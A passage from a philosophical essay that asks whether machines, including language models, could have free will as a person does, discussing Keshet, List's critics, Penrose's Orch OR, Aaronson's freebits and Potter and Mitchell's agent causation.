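
### Is sampling choosing?

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models don't choose anything. Keshet holds that only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A wrong reading means the thermometer is faulty, but the thermometer hasn't made a mistaken judgment. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences also get their meaning from people,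 so the model has no commitments and therefore neither moral responsibility nor the kind of free will that responsibility requires.

He adds that picking a model's next word at random does not help, because randomness is not authorship. This luck objection is as strong here as it was against Ruth's undetermined choice of tea, so it can't separate her from the machine. If noise tips some of her choices, that noise doesn't make her their author either. Whatever makes the choices hers must lie in the rest of the process, and the same goes for a language model.

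Keshet's case therefore depends on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to it. He supports this mainly by arguing that developers train models to predict text, not to track the truth. But a system can develop accurate internal states because they help it do something else, just as people have beliefs even though evolution selected brains for reproduction. List cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence that models represent the world, though Keshet can answer that the representations still mean nothing to the model.

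He also says that sampling plays no part in training. That was true of the original method, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples whole answers and training strengthens the tendencies behind the successful ones. Models trained this way are more than records of how people write, but it is less clear whether they take a stand on anything. Keshet points out that a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without trying to reconcile the two. People do this too, but they can usually feel embarrassed about it and change.

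His conclusion applies only to systems that produce text as current models do. He allows that physical processes might give rise to the right kind of meaning, so he does not rule out that some other machine could have it.

### The critique from Sharif University

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran argue that List's conditions describe functional autonomy, the ability to pursue goals flexibly without supervision. They say that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They argue that this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing, and that moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms. They place all current AI systems at the level of functional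 autonomy, and warn that if people call such systems free, developers will say "the system decided, not us".

List has answers to several of these points:

- **Responsibility.** He says explicitly that free will is not enough for it. A developer who releases a dangerous agent can be to blame whether or not the agent is free, just as a general can be to blame for what soldiers freely do.
- **Causes at the level of the mind.** The critics say that List treats descriptions of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries without causal power. But his condition of causal control requires that such states make a difference to what an agent does.
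- **The source of goals.** The critics object that developers supply a machine's goals. Ruth didn't choose her first goals either, and Strawson's regress suggests that nobody could.
- **Public opinion.** The critics cite experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they took them to be conscious. These are evidence about how people use the words, and people could be wrong about what freedom requires.

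The suggestion about revising goals is the strongest part of the critique. Someone who can ask whether her career is worth having is freer than someone who can only pursue it efficiently, and List's conditions don't capture the difference. But a machine might be able to revise its goals too. The critics must also claim that goals can't be revised properly without feeling, and List could accept everything in the critique except that claim.

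### Which views treat people and machines alike?

Suppose engineers built a machine with states that functioned as Ruth's memories, desires and doubts do. It would weigh options as she does and have the same odds of choosing each drink. Current language models are not like this, but the case shows what each view depends on.

| View | Is the machine as free as Ruth? | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
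| Hobart, Dennett, McCarthy and List | Yes | Nothing, if the machine really works as she does |
| Strawson | Yes, since neither is ultimately responsible | Nothing |
| Doyle and Kane | Only if both have real chance in the right place | The source of the randomness |
| Agent causation | Only if the machine also has the power to cause events as a whole agent | A power that organisation alone doesn't provide |
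| Keshet | Only if its states mean something to it | Meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter |
| The Sharif critique | Only if it has feelings and can revise its ultimate goals | Consciousness |

Doyle's and Kane's requirement oddly implies that if the machine used pseudo-random numbers, engineers could make it free by plugging in a device that measures quantum events, and neither the machine nor its friends would notice. If Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics is correct, Ruth's brain contains no real chance, so by the same requirement she would be no freer than the machine was before the change.

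The premises about meaning and consciousness are harder to assess, because the machine would insist as sincerely as Ruth does that its choices mattered to it. Chalmers would expect the machine to be right, since he thinks experience depends on organisation. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue could say that Ruth chooses and the machine doesn't, even though both weigh the same reasons in the same way and reach for the same tin.

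## Are there only three options?

As a matter of logic, earlier events and the laws of nature either determined Ruth's choice of tea on Tuesday or did not. If they did not, the laws may have given her choice a definite probability, or a soul may have made it, but logic does not rule out other explanations.

Rules and chance describe how far the past and the laws of nature determine what Ruth does, while a soul is one possible cause of her actions. The usual three options leave out two other possibilities. The past and the laws might not fix even the probability of what she does, and the cause might be Ruth as a physical whole.

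They also leave open whether anyone could calculate what the laws fix, which matters for machines. People who think a computer could match Ruth if she has no soul usually reason like this:

1. No soul steers Ruth's body.
2. So the laws governing her physical parts fix what she does, or at least the odds.
3. A program can calculate whatever those laws fix.
4. So a computer with a source of randomness could behave as she does.

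Steps 2 and 3 both have critics who don't appeal to a soul.

### Fixed but impossible to calculate

A law can fix a series of outcomes that no program can work out. Suppose every computer program has a number. On day *n*, a law of nature makes Ruth drink coffee if program *n* would eventually stop when given the number *n* as its input, and tea if it would run forever. Every program either stops or doesn't, so the law fixes her drink every day and leaves nothing to chance.

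Suppose someone writes a program called Forecaster, which takes the number of any day and prints Ruth's drink. Someone could then use it to build a second program, Spoiler, which runs Forecaster on any number it is given. If the answer is "coffee", Spoiler runs for ever, and if the answer is "tea", it stops. Spoiler has a number too, say 5,000. If Forecaster predicts coffee for day 5,000, Spoiler runs for ever when given 5,000, so Ruth has tea. If Forecaster predicts tea, Spoiler stops, so Ruth has coffee. Forecaster is wrong either way, so no program can forecast Ruth's drink on every day.

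Known physical laws seem to be ones that a computer can simulate, given the starting conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that physicists have been finding such laws for centuries and have never found one that a computer can't simulate.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain depends on a law that nobody has found yet. His version of Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem leads him to conclude that human understanding does something no program can do. He looks for the missing law in the process by which a quantum superposition gives way to a single outcome, known as collapse. An object in a superposition of two places would bend space and time in two ways at once. Penrose argues that this is unstable and lasts for roughly

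*t* = *ħ*/*E*,

where *ħ* is a constant of quantum mechanics and *E* is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass in superposition and with how far apart the two positions are. A heavy object would therefore collapse almost immediately, while an electron could stay in superposition for a very long time.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that such collapses happen in microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons, and that each one is a moment of consciousness. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe how the theory's figures have changed. In the original version, each collapse took 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, and involved about 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules. Since 2014 the theory has also allowed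 collapses that take a ten-millionth of a second. A superposition that short would be much easier to protect from decoherence, but by the same formula it would have to include about 10¹⁵ molecules.

Wiest (2025), a supporter, gives the most favourable recent account of the evidence in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. Half a dose of the anaesthetic isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane works like one full dose, although the two gases have very different effects on a receptor that many researchers consider a main target. This suggests that anaesthetics share some other target. In a computer model, how strongly several anaesthetics bind to tubulin predicted their potency. Wiest's own laboratory did the experiment in which a microtubule drug delayed unconsciousness in rats, and Ma and Wang report that another group broadly repeated the result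 in mice with different drugs. Anaesthetics also affect microtubules outside the body. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the figures from one experiment, in which energy from light travelled 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, but only 5.6 or 5.8 when an anaesthetic was present.

These results make it fairly plausible that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. They are much weaker evidence for quantum computation, because ordinary chemistry could explain them. Wiest also cites brain scans that supposedly detected quantum entanglement in conscious people. Critics think the signal may come from the pulsing of blood, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, concludes that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules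 in a living brain. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026), even Echternach, a sympathetic author, wants researchers to measure directly how long quantum states last in microtubules before asking what those states do.

Physicists have tested the claim about gravity separately. In the simplest model, a randomly fluctuating field causes collapse, which should jostle charged particles and make them give off faint radiation. Experimenters under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for that radiation in germanium and did not find it. Physics World reported a later analysis that called Orch OR "highly implausible" if it relies on this model. But according to *Wavefunction Collapse in String Theory* (2026), the model came from physicist Lajos Diósi, and Penrose never committed to a specific account of how collapse unfolds. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational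 self-energy* (2025) points out that the experiment does not rule out theories without a fluctuating field. Penrose's general idea therefore survives, partly because it makes fewer definite predictions.

None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is uncomputable. In Diósi's model, collapse is random with odds that a program can calculate, so a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate it. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can compute any function that a quantum computer can. So step 3 could be true even if microtubules contain long-lasting quantum states and gravity makes them collapse. Aaronson thinks the best physical support Penrose offers is a theorem that no program can always tell whether two four-dimensional shapes are equivalent. Some attempts at a quantum theory of gravity add up contributions from all such shapes, so the theorem might matter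 to physics, but this is speculation. The case for uncomputable brains depends almost entirely on the argument from Gödel, which has serious problems.

If Penrose is right, nobody could reproduce Ruth by programming a computer with the laws that govern her brain. Even so, a finite table like Block's could in principle list the odds of her possible replies in every conversation that could fit into her lifetime, though there might be no method for filling it in. Engineers might also build a machine that used the same physics as her brain, though it would not be a digital computer. Uncomputable physics would also do little to explain experience. Aaronson asks why a computer with an attachment that solved uncomputable problems should perceive the redness of red any better than one without it.

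### Uncertainty without odds

Aaronson is interested in a different gap, the step from "not determined" to "random". Almost everyone would give a probability of one half to the Dow Jones index ending in an even digit three weeks from now, but there is no agreed way to work out the odds that people will make contact with aliens within 500 years. Economists call the second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

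The difference matters in practice. A program that crashes on the number 3456 will rarely crash if its numbers come from a random-number generator, but it may crash all the time if a user types them, because 3456 may be the one number the user cares about.

Someone with Knightian uncertainty about Ruth might say that her probability of choosing coffee is between 0.6 and 0.8, and refuse to be more precise. If no more precise probability exists in the world either, her share of coffees could drift within that range forever. Some statisticians reply that anyone's uncertainty amounts to exact odds, which we can discover by offering that person bets. Aaronson answers that a sensible person may decline both sides of a bet. Two people who do name odds may also disagree without either being mistaken.

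He says that a system has Knightian freedom if no outside observer could predict its behaviour, even probabilistically, without destroying the system. He looks for the source of such freedom in the state of the universe at the Big Bang. The laws of physics describe how one state leads to another, but no known law fixes the starting state or gives odds for it. In classical physics this wouldn't protect Ruth from prediction, because an observer could in principle measure all her particles to any precision. Quantum mechanics rules out such measurement, because the no-cloning theorem implies that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or find out exactly what it is.

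The proof is short. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Anyone who measures it gets 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|², and loses all other information about α and β. Suppose a machine can copy a qubit in state |0⟩ and a qubit in state |1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat a combination of states as the same combination of what it does to each. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it will therefore produce

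α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two real copies would be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

If α and β are equal, someone who measures two real copies gets different digits half of the time, but she never does with the machine's output.

Aaronson suggests that some qubits may have reached us from the early universe without passing through anything that an observer could have measured to predict their states. He calls them freebits. Most light doesn't contain any. If a faulty laser in the next room alters a beam's polarisation, an observer can examine the laser and predict the change. But a photon left over from the early universe might be a freebit. If it hit Ruth's brain, it could shift a few molecules near an ion channel, cause a neuron to fire and change whether she chooses tea or coffee.

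In that case nobody could make an exact copy of Ruth. A scanner could record how her neurons connect, but it would disturb any unknown quantum state it tried to read. Physicists can move such a state by quantum teleportation, which destroys the original. Perfect teleportation could therefore send Ruth to Mars but not leave another Ruth on Earth. This limit is stricter than the one chaos or ordinary chance would impose, because they still allow a copy to have the same odds as Ruth of acting in a given way.

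Scientists could show that freebits do not matter in several ways:

- Neuroscientists might learn to predict people's odds as accurately as physicists predict those of a radioactive atom.
- Tiny quantum events might take too long to affect a decision. Aaronson thinks ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would be absurd.
- The events might also leave traces outside the brain, which an observer could measure instead.
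- Physicists might trace all the relevant quantum states back to something measurable, or find that the universe began in a state with a simple description.

Tracing the states back already seriously threatens the idea. The oldest light we can detect left a hot plasma about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that physicists understand this plasma well, so it plays the same role as the faulty laser. Aaronson replied that physicists once thought radiation from black holes carried no information about what had fallen in, and now have evidence that it does. He accepted that closer study might rule out the oldest light as a source of freebits. He also recognised that it would be strange if Ruth lost her freedom by going down a mine deep enough to block that light.

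Even if freebits exist, they may not be a real alternative to chance. The universe presumably began in some particular state, and that state and the laws of physics would together fix Ruth's odds, even if nobody could discover them. Aaronson declines to take this God's-eye view. Freebits would clearly limit what anyone inside the universe could know about the odds, but it is much less clear that the odds wouldn't exist.

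It is also unclear how a photon from the early universe would make a choice Ruth's own. Aaronson borrows an idea from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The microscopic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so we could say that Ruth's choice explains the photon's earlier state rather than the reverse. Aaronson allows this only for states that have left no other trace, which prevents time-travel paradoxes. The idea seems consistent, but nothing in physics favours it over the ordinary view that the photon affected Ruth. Aaronson himself is sceptical of the whole picture, and regards Knightian freedom as at most a necessary condition for free will.

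He sees no barrier to a digital computer passing the Turing test. An imperfect copy of Ruth, made from measurements that did her no harm, might fool her friends and family for decades. If freebits matter, step 3 fails for Ruth in particular, because nobody could give the program an accurate enough description of her to start from. A machine that only had to behave like a person, not Ruth specifically, would not need such a description.

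In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, an AI talks as well as any person, but when it can't decide between two options, it uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break the tie. If the gerbil has Knightian freedom, the AI seems to have it too, and would lose it if someone unplugged the box. Aaronson answers that engineers could replace the gerbil with another source of noise and leave the AI's program unchanged, whereas in a brain the noise may be inseparable from the thinking. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. If neuroscientists could replace the noise in Ruth's brain without affecting her memory or character, the noise would be as separable from her thinking as the gerbil is from the AI's program.

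### Causes at the level of the whole organism

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that a physical organism can cause its own actions as a whole. O'Connor and Steward had already defended views of this kind. Potter and Mitchell add eight conditions, drawn largely from biology, which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- It has a boundary, such as a cell membrane, that separates it from its surroundings.
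- It keeps itself going, even as its atoms come and go.
- It is active without waiting for a stimulus.
- Its parts depend on one another so closely that no single part causes what it does.
- The physics of its smallest parts leaves more than one outcome open.
- Many different arrangements of those parts have the same effect on its behaviour.
- Evolution and learning have shaped how it responds to things.
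- Things can be good or bad for the whole system, and not just for its parts.

One of Potter and Mitchell's examples is a bacterium swimming towards food. Biologists can trace a chain of chemical events from a sensor on the cell's surface to its tail. But the cell's metabolic state alters how the chain works, and the cell responds to how the concentration of food changes as it moves. It is built to swim towards food because that helped its ancestors survive. They say that the food therefore means something good to the bacterium, and that this meaning helps cause its movement.

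Much of Potter and Mitchell's argument depends on different arrangements having the same effect. Suppose a neuron fires if at least three of its five inputs are active. Of the 32 combinations of inputs, 16 make it fire. Swapping one of these 16 for another wouldn't stop the neuron firing, so it matters that at least three inputs are active, but not which ones. They conclude that the cause is the higher-level pattern and not the particular arrangement of particles that happened to produce it.

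Kim objected to causes of this kind much as he did to souls. If the state of Ruth's particles can explain why her hand moves, Ruth as a whole seems to have nothing left to do. If she doesn't change the odds set by her particles, she only duplicates what they do. If she does change them, she breaks the laws that govern her particles, and experimenters could in principle detect this, as they could detect a soul.

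Potter and Mitchell reply that quantum mechanics doesn't fix what Ruth's particles will do next, so the particles can't be the whole explanation. But quantum mechanics does fix the odds, and if Ruth as a whole were bound by those odds, she would have no more room to act than a soul bound by them. The point about patterns doesn't depend on indeterminism either. A vending machine that accepts £1 in any combination of coins responds to the total, whichever coins make it up, without adding anything to the laws that govern its parts.

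They also argue that a description of Ruth's particles at one moment leaves out the history that made her brain respond as it does. That history is needed to explain why she has the brain she has, but it can affect what she does today only through the traces it has left in her. An atom-for-atom duplicate of Ruth assembled this morning would have the same odds of choosing coffee, despite having no childhood or ancestors.

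Potter and Mitchell are persuasive about explanation. "She wanted something light" better explains why Ruth had tea than a list of her particles would, much as List thinks the agent's level is the right one for describing her alternatives. But Potter and Mitchell have not shown that she has powers beyond those of her parts in their actual arrangement. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) also argues that physics doesn't support determinism, and that people can control which of several open actions they take, so their choices are neither predetermined nor a matter of luck. If the laws fix the odds of those actions, his view faces the same dilemma.

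On this reading, the argument about machines still works for behaviour. A program that modelled Ruth's parts and their organisation would have the same odds as she does, because the model would include the organisation. It would be harder for the program to work by the same kind of process as Ruth. A simulation of her on a server would not have to keep itself alive, because technicians would supply the electricity and replace broken parts. Current language models meet some of the eight conditions. For example, training has shaped how they respond, and many slightly different voltages in a chip count as the same digit. But very little is good or bad for a language model in the way that food is good for a bacterium.

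Potter and Mitchell don't claim that only living things can be agents. A robot that found its own energy, repaired itself and learned to avoid damage would meet more of their conditions than even a fluent chatbot does. If whole organisms changed the odds that physics gives to their parts, engineers who simulated only the parts would get Ruth's behaviour wrong. They would also have to discover the laws for whole organisms, but a computer could follow those laws too, unless they were uncomputable.
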